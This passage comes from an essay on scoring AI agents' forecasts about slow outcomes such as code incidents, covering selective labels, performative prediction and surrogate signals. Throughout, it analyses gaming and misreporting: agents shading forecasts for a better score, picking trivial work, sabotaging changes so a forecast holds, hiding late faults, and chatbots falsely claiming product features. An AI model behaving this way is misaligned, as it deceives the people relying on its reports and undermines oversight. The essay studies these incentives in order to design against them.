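ALFWorld attempts last at most 50 steps and WebShop attempts at most 15. In both, the result is known as soon as an attempt ends. In the experiment with mixed credit, one round of attempts and training took about 372 seconds, so the full run of 300 updates would take about 31 hours. A company that observes each outcome for 30 days would not have its first complete outcome by then.

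Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers for *The Horizon Gap* and found that a single result at the end of a task becomes less informative as the task takes more steps. They, too, measure a task's length in steps rather than days, and most research on "long-horizon" agents barely covers outcomes that arrive weeks later. Zhang lists rewards that are "delayed indefinitely" among the largely unsolved cases, and notes that tests have mostly covered 5 to 30 turns, while coding agents often take more than 50.

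The lack of other attempts to compare is a bigger obstacle than the wait. Self-Credit, RELACE and the mixed method all compare several attempts at the same task, but a merged change has only one result. Even if every attempt could run in production, their results would rarely differ. When each attempt has a 99.8% chance of causing no incident, all eight attempts in a group will succeed 98.4% of the time, and the model can't learn from comparing them.

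One recent method needs no rivals and is designed for long delays. Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026), in *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, give the example of a podcast recommendation that affects what a listener plays over the following weeks and whether they are still active months later. Their method gives the record to a language model (they used Claude Sonnet 4.5), which lists the earlier events that explain each outcome and assigns each event a weight. A program then divides the reward in proportion to the weights. It can repeat this for the events it has just credited, moving the reward further back while keeping the total the same.

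For the export job, the model might attribute 80% of the crash to the date function and 20% to a colleague's change to the memory settings. With a penalty of −1, the date function would get −0.8. In its next explanation, the model might assign −0.6 of this to deleting the code for the old format and −0.2 to testing only recent dates. The other changes would get nothing, even if they were made just before the crash.

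This method was compared with LaRe, which also uses a language model to assign credit, in Crafter, a survival game in which the reward came only at the end. It did about twice as well as LaRe when attempts could last 1,000 steps, but the two were close at 150 steps. Corcoll and colleagues also tested their approach on a large streaming service's recommender. The trained system reproduced 3.75 times as many of the logged recommendations as the baseline did, and 3.86 times as many of those that had led to further listening. This doesn't show that listeners would have stayed longer, because the test replayed old logs and the training reward was the number of later events that a language model had linked to each recommendation.

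The record alone may not be enough to show that a plausible explanation is wrong. Zhang proves that when something outside the record affects the outcome, the agent's text, actions and results can be equally consistent with an action having helped or hurt. If an agent skips its checks only on repositories where a hidden safeguard catches every error, its record will look excellent, but it doesn't show what would happen if the agent skipped them elsewhere.

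Zhang shows that you can get an unbiased estimate of how much a choice mattered in a particular situation by restoring that situation, trying two actions under the same conditions and averaging the difference in reward. For the date function, a company could restore the repository and the agent's context to the moment before the agent deleted the old code. It could then let the agent continue many times with the deletion and many times without it, running the export each time on the customer records that caused the crash. Identical restarts can end differently, so the company should first measure how much they vary.

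The replay gives the rival versions an outcome that group-relative training could use, because the crash supplied the input that the original tests lacked. But this outcome is narrower than the one in the claim. A version that handles the old date might still cause some other incident in production that the replay wouldn't reveal.

Changes that run for 30 days without incident leave nothing to replay, and each adds very little to training. If 998 changes in 1,000 succeed and the forecast is 99.8%, a success has an advantage of +0.002 and a failure has −0.998. One failure therefore weighs as much in training as 499 successes, so the company has good reason to spend an engineer's time finding the decision that caused it.

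## What if the claim decides whether the outcome happens or is seen?

A forecast is easiest to score when it has no effect on what it predicts, as with a weather forecast. But a company asks an agent whether a change is safe so that it can act on the answer. The company may never merge a change the agent calls unsafe, and reviewers may check it less carefully if the agent calls it safe. The agent often wrote the change too, so it can influence the outcome through its work as well as its report.

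### When nobody sees what a blocked change would have done

Suppose an agent gives every change to date-handling code a 60% chance of causing no incident, when the true figure is 99%, and the company blocks them all. The blocked changes never run, so no outcome can show that the estimate was too low. If the agent had instead wrongly called a change safe, an incident might have shown the mistake.

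Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, call this the selective labels problem, in which a decision about a case determines whether anyone observes its outcome. A bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. A model trained on approved applicants may predict their repayments well but be badly wrong about rejected applicants, and more data on approved applicants doesn't help.

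Retraining can even make a model more pessimistic about cases it wrongly rejects. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example in which every case would succeed, but the model accepts only one type, which makes up a tenth of the cases. Raising the model's single parameter makes the model more confident about the accepted type and more pessimistic about the rejected type. Retraining on only the accepted cases, which all succeed, pushes the parameter to its upper limit, whereas retraining on all the outcomes would have pushed it to its lower limit.

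In a talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Michael Manapat describes how the payments company Stripe trained a model to block fraudulent payments. A year later, Stripe trained a new model in the same way, and it did much worse in tests. The first model had blocked many of the frauds that the second one needed to learn from. Fraudsters also adapt, but Manapat says that this doesn't explain such a large drop.

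### Releasing a few blocked changes at random

The standard remedy is to let a small random share of the blocked cases through. If a company releases 2% of its blocked changes, each released change stands for 50, so

estimated failures among blocked changes = 50 × failures among released changes.

The company uses the same weight of 50 in training, and a weight of 1 for the changes it would have merged anyway.

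In the earlier example of 100,000 changes, the riskiest 10,000 include 120 that would cause an incident. If the company blocks those 10,000 but releases 200 of them at random, it should expect 2.4 incidents. Each failing change counts 50 times if it is released and not at all if it stays blocked. The resulting estimate of the 120 is right on average, but its standard error is about 77, nearly two thirds of the true number. About 9% of the time, none of the released changes fails and the estimate is zero. Reducing the error to a fifth of the true number would take about ten such batches, or a million changes. Training has the same problem, because two or three released failures would carry about 60% of the total weight of all failures.

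A small sample is much better at detecting overestimated risks. If the agent gave each of those 10,000 changes a 40% chance of causing an incident, about 80 of the 200 released changes should cause one. If only two or three do, the forecasts were far too pessimistic.

Whether this is worthwhile depends mainly on how much damage a released change can do. If each incident wastes 1,000 hours of work, the 2.4 incidents waste 2,400 hours. If the company can limit the damage to 20 hours per incident, by releasing the change to only a small share of users and keeping the old version ready, they waste 48. But an hour on one machine would not have revealed the fault in the date function. The change has to stay in use for the whole observation window, and the resulting label is valid only for the exposure the change had.

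Restoring the old code can't reverse some effects, such as deleted records or leaked data. A company should keep changes with such risks out of the random release and accept that it will learn little about them this way. Leaving them out doesn't meet the requirement Chen and colleagues call "overlap", that every kind of case must have some chance of getting a label.

Manapat, at Stripe, recommends releasing more payments near the blocking threshold, where the model's predictions are least certain, and very few of those scored as almost certainly fraudulent. Each released payment is weighted by one divided by its chance of release. This spends a fixed budget for deliberate losses on the payments that provide the most information. A company could do the same with code, as long as it records each change's chance of release and then uses a random number to decide whether to release it.

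Engineers shouldn't choose which blocked changes look harmless enough to release. Their choices may depend on something that isn't in the data, and weights calculated from the data can't correct for it. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) shows this in a simulation based on a problem in cardiology. The choice of whom to test depended partly on an unrecorded factor, and weighting by the recorded factors made no difference. Weights that took the unrecorded factor into account restored some ability to rank patients correctly, with an AUROC of 0.638.

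If a company won't release changes at random, it can learn some of the same information by comparing reviewers. Suppose it assigns similar changes at random to two reviewers, and the lenient one merges everything the strict one would and more. The strict reviewer merges 80% of changes, and 0.1% of all changes assigned to that reviewer cause an incident. The lenient reviewer merges 90%, and 0.4% cause an incident. The extra 10% of changes account for the extra 0.3%, so about 3% of them cause an incident. This comparison doesn't measure the risk of changes that both reviewers would block. Chen and colleagues give conditions under which such comparisons reveal the risk for all cases, but they consider those conditions too strong for many applications and also derive upper and lower bounds.

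Valdrighi and colleagues use bounds in training. For each rejected case, they assume the worst outcome rate within a plausible range. In a simulated lending problem, this worked almost as well as training with every outcome known. But if nothing is known about the blocked changes, the plausible range runs from 0% to 100% and the bounds are of little use.

The releases may have to continue indefinitely. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) analyses a single kind of case with an unknown success rate. If early results matter more than later ones, the best policy is lenient at first, because each acceptance also provides information, and gets stricter as evidence accumulates. It may eventually stop accepting cases, which also ends the evidence, so an unlucky start can permanently exclude a kind of case worth accepting. If all future results matter equally,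 the best policy always keeps some chance of acceptance.

### When the claim changes the outcome

Most companies probably send a doubtful change to a reviewer or tester rather than discard it. They then see an outcome, but the claim helped produce it. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" in 2020 for predictions that influence what they predict. For example, a newspaper's forecast of a bank run may cause the run.

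Suppose reviewers test a change more thoroughly the less confident the agent is. If the agent reports a 100% chance of no incident, they skim the change, and the true chance is 96%. If it reports 80%, they test thoroughly, find most of the faults, and raise the true chance to 99%. These numbers are invented, and so is the straight line between them:

f(q) = 1.11 − 0.15q,

where q is the reported chance and f(q) is the true chance after that report. An honest report now has to be a fixed point, a value for which f(q) = q. Here that is 96.5%. If the agent reports 96.5%, the reviewers do the amount of testing that makes 96.5% correct.

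The Brier score doesn't reward this report most.

| Reported chance of no incident | True chance after the report | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 96.0% | 0.0400 |
| 96.5% (fixed point) | 96.5% | 0.0336 |
| 91.2% | 97.3% | 0.0298 |
| 80% | 99.0% | 0.0460 |

The agent minimizes its expected penalty by reporting 91.2%, which is 6 points too low. That penalty is (q − f)² + f(1 − f), where q is the reported chance of success and f is the actual chance given that report. The usual proof that honesty is best assumes that the second term doesn't depend on the report, but here a lower report leads to more testing, which makes success more certain and so easier to predict. The company gets a slightly safer change, but it also pays for testing that an honest report wouldn't have prompted.

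The influence can also work the other way. An incident reviewer might be slower to blame a change that the agent had called safe, so the recorded outcomes would drift towards the claim. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, gives a formula for this case. If the probability moves a fraction α of the way from its original value p towards the report, the report with the best expected Brier score is

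p + α(2p − 1) / (2 − 4α),

limited to values between 0 and 1, when α is below one half. With p at 97% and α at only 0.1, the formula gives more than 100%, so the agent does best to claim certainty. Chan proves that in this model no strictly proper scoring rule makes the honest report optimal unless p is 0%, 50% or 100%.

Chan also considers audits that penalise misreporting. If the expected penalty is five times the squared exaggeration, the best report in this example falls from 100% to 97.8%. Heavier penalties bring it closer to the true probability. But the auditor needs to know roughly what that probability was, and a company that knew it would have little need for the forecast. Chan adds that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

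### How far a better scoring rule can help

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that this problem is general. Under fairly mild assumptions, the report with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point, whichever smooth, strictly proper rule one uses. For the Brier score with two outcomes, they also prove that the best report differs from the true probability by at most the strength of the influence times the report's distance from 50%. In the testing example, this limit is 0.15 × 41.2 points, or about 6 points, which equals the actual error.

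If the question has only two possible outcomes and the strength of the influence has a known limit, a suitable scoring rule can make the error as small as one likes. But such a rule rewards accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare it to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two thirds but only cents near one half. They prove that every rule with this guarantee has this imbalance, and that the imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. A model trained under such a rule might learn very little about some probabilities.

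When a question has three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every influence of a given strength that the claim could have on the outcome. This applies even to a question with only the answers "no incident", "minor incident" and "serious incident".

Changing the training procedure may work better. A company can treat the recorded outcome as given and train the model to match it, without rewarding the model for its effect on the outcome. Suppose the agent starts by reporting 100%, and 96% of its changes turn out to be harmless. It learns to report 96%, so reviewers test a little more, and 96.6% are harmless. After the next round it reports 96.6%, and 96.5% are harmless. The reports settle at the fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this kind of training converges under certain conditions, including that the report's influence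 on the outcome isn't too strong.

Asking a new model an old question, as described in the section on late outcomes, also removes the incentive to influence the outcome, because the new forecast can't alter what has already happened. The objection raised in that section still applies in part, because the old outcome reflects how much testing followed the old report. Repeated rounds can correct for this if each new model's reports are used in practice before the next round.

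*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several other ways manipulation could still return, including models that search for the forecast with the best expected score and selection between competing models. For example, if a company trains ten versions of an agent and keeps the one with the best live record, it may select a version whose reports happen to influence reviewers.

### Asking what would happen under each decision

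Sometimes an agent has no honest probability to report, because any figure it gives makes a different one true. Suppose an agent reports the probability that a change is harmless, and the company runs extra tests whenever that figure is below 98%. With the tests, 99.5% of changes are harmless, and without them, 96% are. A report of 98% or more therefore makes the true figure 96%, and a lower report makes it 99.5%. If the company's response varied gradually with the report, without jumps, at least one report would match the figure it produced (a fixed point), but a threshold can rule that out.

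*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) recommends asking for a separate forecast for each possible response. The agent would report 96% for ordinary review and 99.5% for extra tests, and both would be right whatever the company decided. This works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the company's decision. If a reviewer reads the forecast and tries harder during an "ordinary" review, some of the original problem remains.

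Using these forecasts to choose between options creates a new problem, because the company can score only the forecast for the option it takes. Othman and Sandholm published a simple example in 2010. Suppose design A has a 50% chance of making a page faster, design B has a 25% chance, and the company picks the design with the higher forecast. If the agent reports honestly, the company picks A and the agent's expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If the agent instead reports 20% for A and 25% for B, the company picks B and the expected penalty falls to 0.19. Because the company never tries A, it has no outcome to check the false forecast against.

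Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule of the usual kind can fix this. As Hudson explains it, the theorem covers a single forecaster, a decision-maker who always takes the option with the most attractive forecast, and a scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike. Under these conditions, no rule ensures both that the forecaster is honest about the best option and that the decision-maker takes it. Each published answer gives up one of these conditions.

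Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011) gave up always taking the best option. Their decision-maker chooses at random, gives every option some chance, and divides the score by the chance of the option taken. If the company takes option a with probability P(a) and the forecast for a has an expected score S(a), the agent expects

Σ P(a) · S(a) / P(a) = Σ S(a),

which doesn't depend on the choice. The agent therefore gains nothing by steering the decision. The method is the same as giving randomly released changes a weight of 50, and it has the same drawbacks. If the company takes design B only 2% of the time and B succeeds against a forecast of 25%, the Brier penalty of 0.56 becomes 28. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, list the costs as inferior decisions, highly variable rewards and large worst-case losses. Hudson adds that people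 often can't commit themselves to taking a really bad option, even rarely.

For code review, the randomness can be fairly harmless. A company could give extra tests to a random 5% of the changes it would normally review quickly. That takes testers' time but shouldn't cause incidents. It would also show how much the extra tests help, which the comparison of RADAR's changes with others couldn't. Skipping tests on changes with doubtful forecasts would be more dangerous, and the company should do so only for changes it can easily undo.

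Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) reward the expert in proportion to how good the result is for the decision-maker, rather than treating all outcomes alike, so both want the same decision. The earlier points system for the bare claim "safe to merge" works similarly if the company merges exactly when the agent makes the claim. The company has to put a value on each outcome, which is hard in general but may be manageable for ordinary merges. However, all forecasts that lead to the same decision earn the same expected reward. Boeken and colleagues show that adding a proper score makes the forecast for the chosen option accurate too, as long as the score is too small to change which option is best.

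Hudson keeps both conditions but uses at least two forecasters. Each receives its own proper score minus the average score of the others. If the chosen option is easier to forecast, all of them score better, so none gains from steering the decision towards it. Suppose one agent gives design A 20%, the other honestly gives it 50%, and the company believes the more optimistic forecast and picks A. The first agent expects a penalty of 0.34 and the second 0.25, so the second does better by 0.09. If both said 20%, either could gain by switching to the truth. This avoids the flaw in the parimutuel score for earthquake forecasts, because the amount subtracted doesn't depend on the agent's own forecast for the option taken. The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, which agents with different information about a codebase would not.

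Another approach is to score only the inaccuracy and leave out the unpredictability. Boeken and colleagues do this with several outcomes of the same forecast. If n changes received the forecast q and a share s of them were harmless, the penalty is

(s − q)² − s(1 − s) / (n − 1).

On average this equals (q − f)², the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability. In the example with extra testing, the expected penalty is 0 at the fixed point and 0.0038 for the report of 91.2%, so honesty is best again. A company would have to group similar changes to use this, since a single merge has only one outcome.

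### When the forecaster also acts

An agent that writes the code can make outcomes more predictable without influencing any reviewer, for example by choosing trivial work. A spelling correction that is harmless 99.99% of the time has an expected Brier penalty of 0.0001 for an honest forecast, compared with 0.0291 for a rewritten date function that is harmless 97% of the time. Adding a reward for correctness doesn't remove the incentive to choose trivial work, because the agent then expects a total score of 0.9998 for the spelling correction and 0.94 for the rewrite. If agents can choose their tasks, the company has to reward useful work as well, or compare each result with what is normal for that kind of task.

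An agent can also make its claim come true by failing on purpose. Tan and colleagues saw this when they rewarded models with the Brier score alone. Their models answered questions, so it is still an inference that a coding agent would do the same.

The agent may also be able to act after making its forecast. If it has reported a 20% chance of success, its Brier penalty will be 0.64 if the change succeeds and 0.04 if it fails, so it would benefit from sabotaging the change. Adding 1 to the reward when the change succeeds reverses the incentive. The reward is then 0.36 for success and −0.04 for failure, and success gives the higher reward for any forecast above 0%.

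That reward doesn't help with faults that appear after the observation window closes. Suppose one version of the date function has a 3% chance of causing an incident in the first 30 days and no chance of causing one later. Another version replaces any date it can't read with a default value, so the export never crashes. It has a 1% chance of causing an incident within 30 days, and a further 10% chance that an accountant finds wrong totals months later. With a 30-day window, an honest agent expects a reward of 0.94 for the first version and 0.98 for the second. Training would favour the second, whether or not the agent reasons about the window. Over a full year, the expected rewards would be 0.94 and 0.79. The company could therefore follow a random sample of changes for a year without telling the agent which ones.

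The preferences for trivial work and late faults are deductions from the scoring formula, but an experiment by Hudson provides some evidence that a forecaster can learn to favour predictable options, in this case by steering someone else's choice. In a small artificial environment, models forecast the results of eight possible actions, and a simulated decision-maker used the forecasts to choose between them. Hudson let training adjust each forecast according to its effect on that choice. The models became very accurate about the actions taken but less accurate about actions in general, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. When the models competed under Hudson's scoring rule, both kinds of accuracy improved and so did the decisions. Hudson built the incentive in on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often it arises by accident.

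In an example closer to ordinary coding work, Cursor's Composer learned to ask the user questions instead of making risky edits. Composer was rewarded for its work, not for forecasts, but an agent that must forecast its own results has the same reason to avoid difficult changes.

### Predicting failure without preventing it

Even an honest and accurate warning helps only if the response to it does more good than harm. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a critic that watched agents work and predicted whether they would fail. The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks it hadn't seen. When it predicted a chance of failure above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. The system could intervene up to three times per task.

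The table shows the share of tasks completed without the critic and with the best and worst of four versions of the intervention. GAIA is a set of tasks for general AI assistants.

| Tasks | Agent | No critic | Best version | Worst version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| HotpotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| HotpotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 34.7% |
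| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% |

On HotpotQA, even the best version of the intervention lowered MiniMax's success by about 26 points. On GAIA, success fell by 30 points or more, though there were only 30 tasks. The interventions helped on ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed without them.

Vasudev and colleagues explain these results by counting two effects. Let p be the failure rate without the critic, r the share of failing attempts that the intervention rescues, and d the share of successful attempts that it ruins. The change in the success rate is

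p · r − (1 − p) · d,

which is positive only if p is greater than d / (r + d). In a pilot with 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen failed 89% of the time, and the intervention rescued about 12% of the failures and ruined about 56% of the successes. The threshold was therefore 82%, and the formula gives a gain of about 4.5 points. With a failure rate of 50%, the same r and d would mean a loss of 22 points.

Nearly all the damage came from interventions in the agent's first two steps, when it was often about to give the right answer. After an interruption, it abandoned that answer, started searching, and triggered more interventions. Better prediction wouldn't have helped much. On HotpotQA, intervening only in attempts that would otherwise fail would have raised success by 4 to 8 points, compared with 7 to 11 points for letting the agent finish two attempts and always choosing the better one. For Qwen,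 the success rate was 51% with the critic's interventions and 49% with random interventions made equally often.

The condition is much harder to meet when failures are rare. If 2 in 1,000 changes cause an incident, then even an intervention that prevented all of those incidents would do more harm than good if it caused an incident in more than 1 in 499 of the other changes. Asking an agent to rewrite a finished change could easily cause that many. Running more tests is less likely to cause incidents, since testing doesn't alter the code.

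A high AUROC may also reflect something the intervention can't change. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) argues that a predictor of coding agents' failures can get a high score just by recognising difficult issues, and that a retry won't help if the issue is too hard for the model. The paper recommends measuring AUROC among attempts at the same issue, and judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) likewise compares successful and failed attempts by the same model at the same task.

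Public services have had similar trouble turning predictions into better results. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that found Wisconsin's system for identifying pupils likely to drop out of school had little or no effect on their success. By contrast, a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University found that an advising programme guided by data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. The university's programme paired the data with a specific form of help, and the trial tested the two together.

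Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, with and without the intervention, before deploying it. A pilot that size is enough when agents often fail, but production incidents are too rare for it. If 1.2% of flagged changes cause an incident and extra review would halve that rate, a company would need about 3,900 flagged changes with the review and 3,900 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

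## Can a claim be scored before its outcome is known?

The claim about the date function takes 30 days to resolve. A company may want a score much sooner, either to decide whether to keep the change or to train the agent that wrote it. It then needs a surrogate outcome, an early signal used in place of the outcome it cares about. The table lists the main candidates.

| Substitute | What it measures | How soon | How it can mislead |
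|---|---|---|---|
| Canary release | errors on a small share of live traffic | hours after release | slow and rare faults don't appear |
| Replay of past traffic | how the new version handles old inputs | before release | future inputs differ, and so may the test environment |
| Simulated consequences | what a model expects to happen | before release | the model may not know the decisive fact |
| Other forecasters | how well a forecast matches theirs | minutes to days | forecasters may share a mistake |
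| Model judge | another model's estimate that the work is right | seconds | the judge may be overconfident or easy to impress |

### A small share of live traffic

In a canary release, the new version handles a small share of live requests while the old version handles the rest, and the company compares their error rates. AWS's "one box" stage works this way.

If 0.1% of requests normally fail and the new version raises this to 0.2%, the number of requests each version must handle to reveal the rise is about

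n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.001 and p₂ is 0.002. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real rise. The answer is about 23,500. The old version usually handles far more traffic than the new one, which pins down its error rate almost exactly, and then the new version needs only about 10,000 requests. A service that gets 100 requests a second and sends 1% of them to the new version collects that many in just under three hours. After one hour it would have 3,600 requests and about 7 errors where 4 are normal, and chance alone produces 7 or more about 7% of the time.

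These figures assume requests fail independently. If one customer's program retries a bad request fifty times, the fifty errors are closer to one piece of evidence than to fifty.

Some faults take time to appear, however many requests the new version handles. A program that fails to release 50 megabytes of memory every hour, on a machine with 16 gigabytes free, runs for 13 days before it crashes. Other faults appear only with unusual input. If one request in a million contains a date that the new code can't read, the error rate rises from 0.1% to 0.1001%, and detecting that rise would take about 16 billion requests per version. Looking for new kinds of error works better, since a single unfamiliar message can be enough, but 10,000 requests have only a 1% chance of including such a date. A canary also misses wrong answers that raise no error, and overloads that occur only when every machine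 runs the new version.

A canary release settles a narrower claim, such as "errors will not double in the first three hours", but does so with real events.

### Replaying past traffic

A company that records its requests can run a month of them through both versions in an afternoon and compare the answers. In the running example, replaying the previous month's export would probably have exposed the fault before the merge, because the records in the old format already existed. A replay can also catch a wrong total that raises no error. It can't include inputs that nobody has sent yet. It also needs stand-ins for outside services, so that it doesn't charge customers twice or delete their records.

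OpenAI has measured how well replay predicts the behaviour of new language models, though not the effects of code changes. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations between users and an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. A grader model then counted misbehaviour in 20 categories, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use, and the rate in each category became the forecast. After the release, the team ran the same grader on real conversations. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For GPT-5.4, the team froze its forecasts before looking at the production rates used to check them, but the forecasts included a change to the method made after the model's release.

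The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. Among categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation got the direction right 84% of the time. In 13 of those cases, OpenAI could also use its usual test, a set of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13, and the usual test did in 7.

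A forecast of no change was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than the previous rate in only 11 of 20 categories, and no better on average. It did better in the 11 categories with large changes, where it was more accurate in 8.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. To find out why, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' messages again in the simulation. The conversations now matched, so any remaining gap had to come from differences in the environment. Most of the large errors came from those differences. With a perfect copy of the environment, they estimate, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. A company that replays traffic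 to test a code change should probably worry more about how accurately it simulates outside services than about whether the replayed requests are typical.

Stand-ins are hardest to build for coding agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls in one session. In one test, a language model simulated the tools' responses in sessions by OpenAI staff. A second model, shown a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real, chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate of guessing, when the simulator had access to the original session, the codebase as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only copies of network services.

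The same graders produced both the forecast and the "real" rate, so both omit any misbehaviour the graders fail to recognise. A simulation is also likely to miss rare failures. One that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. The misbehaviour was also visible in the reply itself, whereas the harm from a code change may come weeks later.

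### Imagining the consequences

When consequences depend on what people do next, there may be nothing to replay. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates the consequences instead. In its main test, a customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has to ask a shop's chatbot which of three products has it. In ordinary training on feedback, an evaluator rates the conversation when it ends. In RLHS (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), the rating comes after the customer has decided what to buy and learned whether the product meets the requirement. During training, a larger language model played the customer and simulated the outcome. The chatbots learned from 10,000 comparisons between pairs of conversations.

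As training on immediate ratings continued, customers' satisfaction rose while their actual benefit fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to say that products had 8K resolution when none did. Liang's team then had 200 people visit a simulated shop and use chatbots trained in the two ways.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
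| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Anyone who looked only at the first row would have thought the two chatbots equally good.

Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to who makes the prediction. An evaluator who rates the conversation immediately has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. If the simulator never sees the conversation, the chatbot can't influence the simulated outcome by talking. The simulator may be inaccurate, but its errors give the chatbot no reason to exaggerate.

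This carries over to code only partly. A company could keep the agent's report from the simulator, so that a confident "safe to merge" doesn't affect the simulation. But the simulator still has to read the code, which the agent also wrote, and the agent could learn to write code whose faults the simulator overlooks. The shop's simulator also had a table of the products' true features. To simulate the date function's first month, a simulator would need to be given the fact that records in the old format exist, and a company that had this fact could have given it to the agent.

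### Correcting for a signal that is sometimes wrong

If a company knows how often an early signal is wrong, it can correct for the errors. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, give a formula for this. Say an engineer examines each change a day after the merge and calls it harmless or harmful. Let e₁ be the share of harmless changes that the engineer wrongly calls harmful, and e₀ the share of harmful changes that the engineer wrongly calls harmless. If S(q, 1) and S(q, 0) are the agent's ordinary scores for a report of q when the change is harmless and harmful, the corrected scores are

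after "harmless": [(1 − e₀) · S(q, 1) − e₁ · S(q, 0)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

after "harmful": [(1 − e₁) · S(q, 0) − e₀ · S(q, 1)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

If an agent reports a 97% chance of no incident, with e₁ at 5% and e₀ at 40%, its ordinary Brier penalty is 0.0009 for a harmless change and 0.9409 for a harmful one. Its corrected penalty is −0.085 if the engineer says "harmless" and 1.625 if the engineer says "harmful". When the change is harmless, the agent gets the first corrected penalty 95% of the time and the second 5% of the time, which averages to 0.0009. When the change is harmful, the average is 0.9409. The agent therefore expects the same score as if the company had waited for the outcome, so an honest report still gives it the best expected score. Without the correction, its best report would be 93.4%, the chance that the engineer says "harmless".

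In this example, the corrected scores have about seven times the variance of ordinary Brier scores, so the company needs about seven times as many claims to get the same precision.

The error rates also have to be accurate, especially when failures are rare. If the engineer flags 7% of harmless changes and the company believes it is 5%, the best report falls from 97% to 93.5%, so an error of two percentage points more than doubles the apparent risk. The formula also uses the same error rates for every change, so an engineer who is good at spotting security holes but bad at spotting date problems would make the agent too confident about dates.

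Liu and Chen show that a company can estimate the error rates without knowing any outcomes. It needs many similar questions, each answered by at least three people. It measures how often one answer is "harmless", how often two answers to the same question are both "harmless", and how often three are. It can then calculate both error rates and the true share of harmless changes from these three frequencies, if it knows which outcome is more common and if people's errors are independent among changes with the same outcome.

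That proviso matters for AI. If the three answers come from copies of one model that always agree, even when they are wrong, the calculation gives error rates of zero.

### Forecasters who score each other

A more direct approach is to reward forecasters for agreeing with others, but this discourages them from reporting what only they know. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025), a review of more than 25 such schemes, gives the example of someone labelling a photo of an Iberian lynx. If others are likely to write "lynx", that person can expect a higher reward for writing "lynx" too. An agent that alone has noticed the old date format has the same incentive to agree with the others.

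Reciprocal scoring, proposed by Karger and colleagues in 2021, reduces this problem by using groups. It scores each group's median forecast by its distance from another group's median, which is usually closer to the truth than any one person's forecast. Karger's team randomly assigned 1,284 people to fixed pay, a proper scoring rule based on the real outcome, or reciprocal scoring. Forecasts under reciprocal scoring were significantly more accurate than under fixed pay and slightly less accurate than under the proper rule, though the second difference could be chance. However, the reference group consisted of "superforecasters", people with an excellent forecasting record, whose own scores depended on real outcomes. The trial therefore shows that people try hard to predict a group they believe to be well informed, but it didn't test two ordinary groups predicting each other.

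Lehmann also describes an experiment in which Gao and colleagues tested an older scheme. People quickly learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better. People who were paid a fixed amount were more truthful. Lehmann concludes that the evidence is still too sparse and weak to recommend any of these schemes.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market in which the last forecaster takes the place of the outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability. The last few forecasters get a flat fee. Everyone else earns

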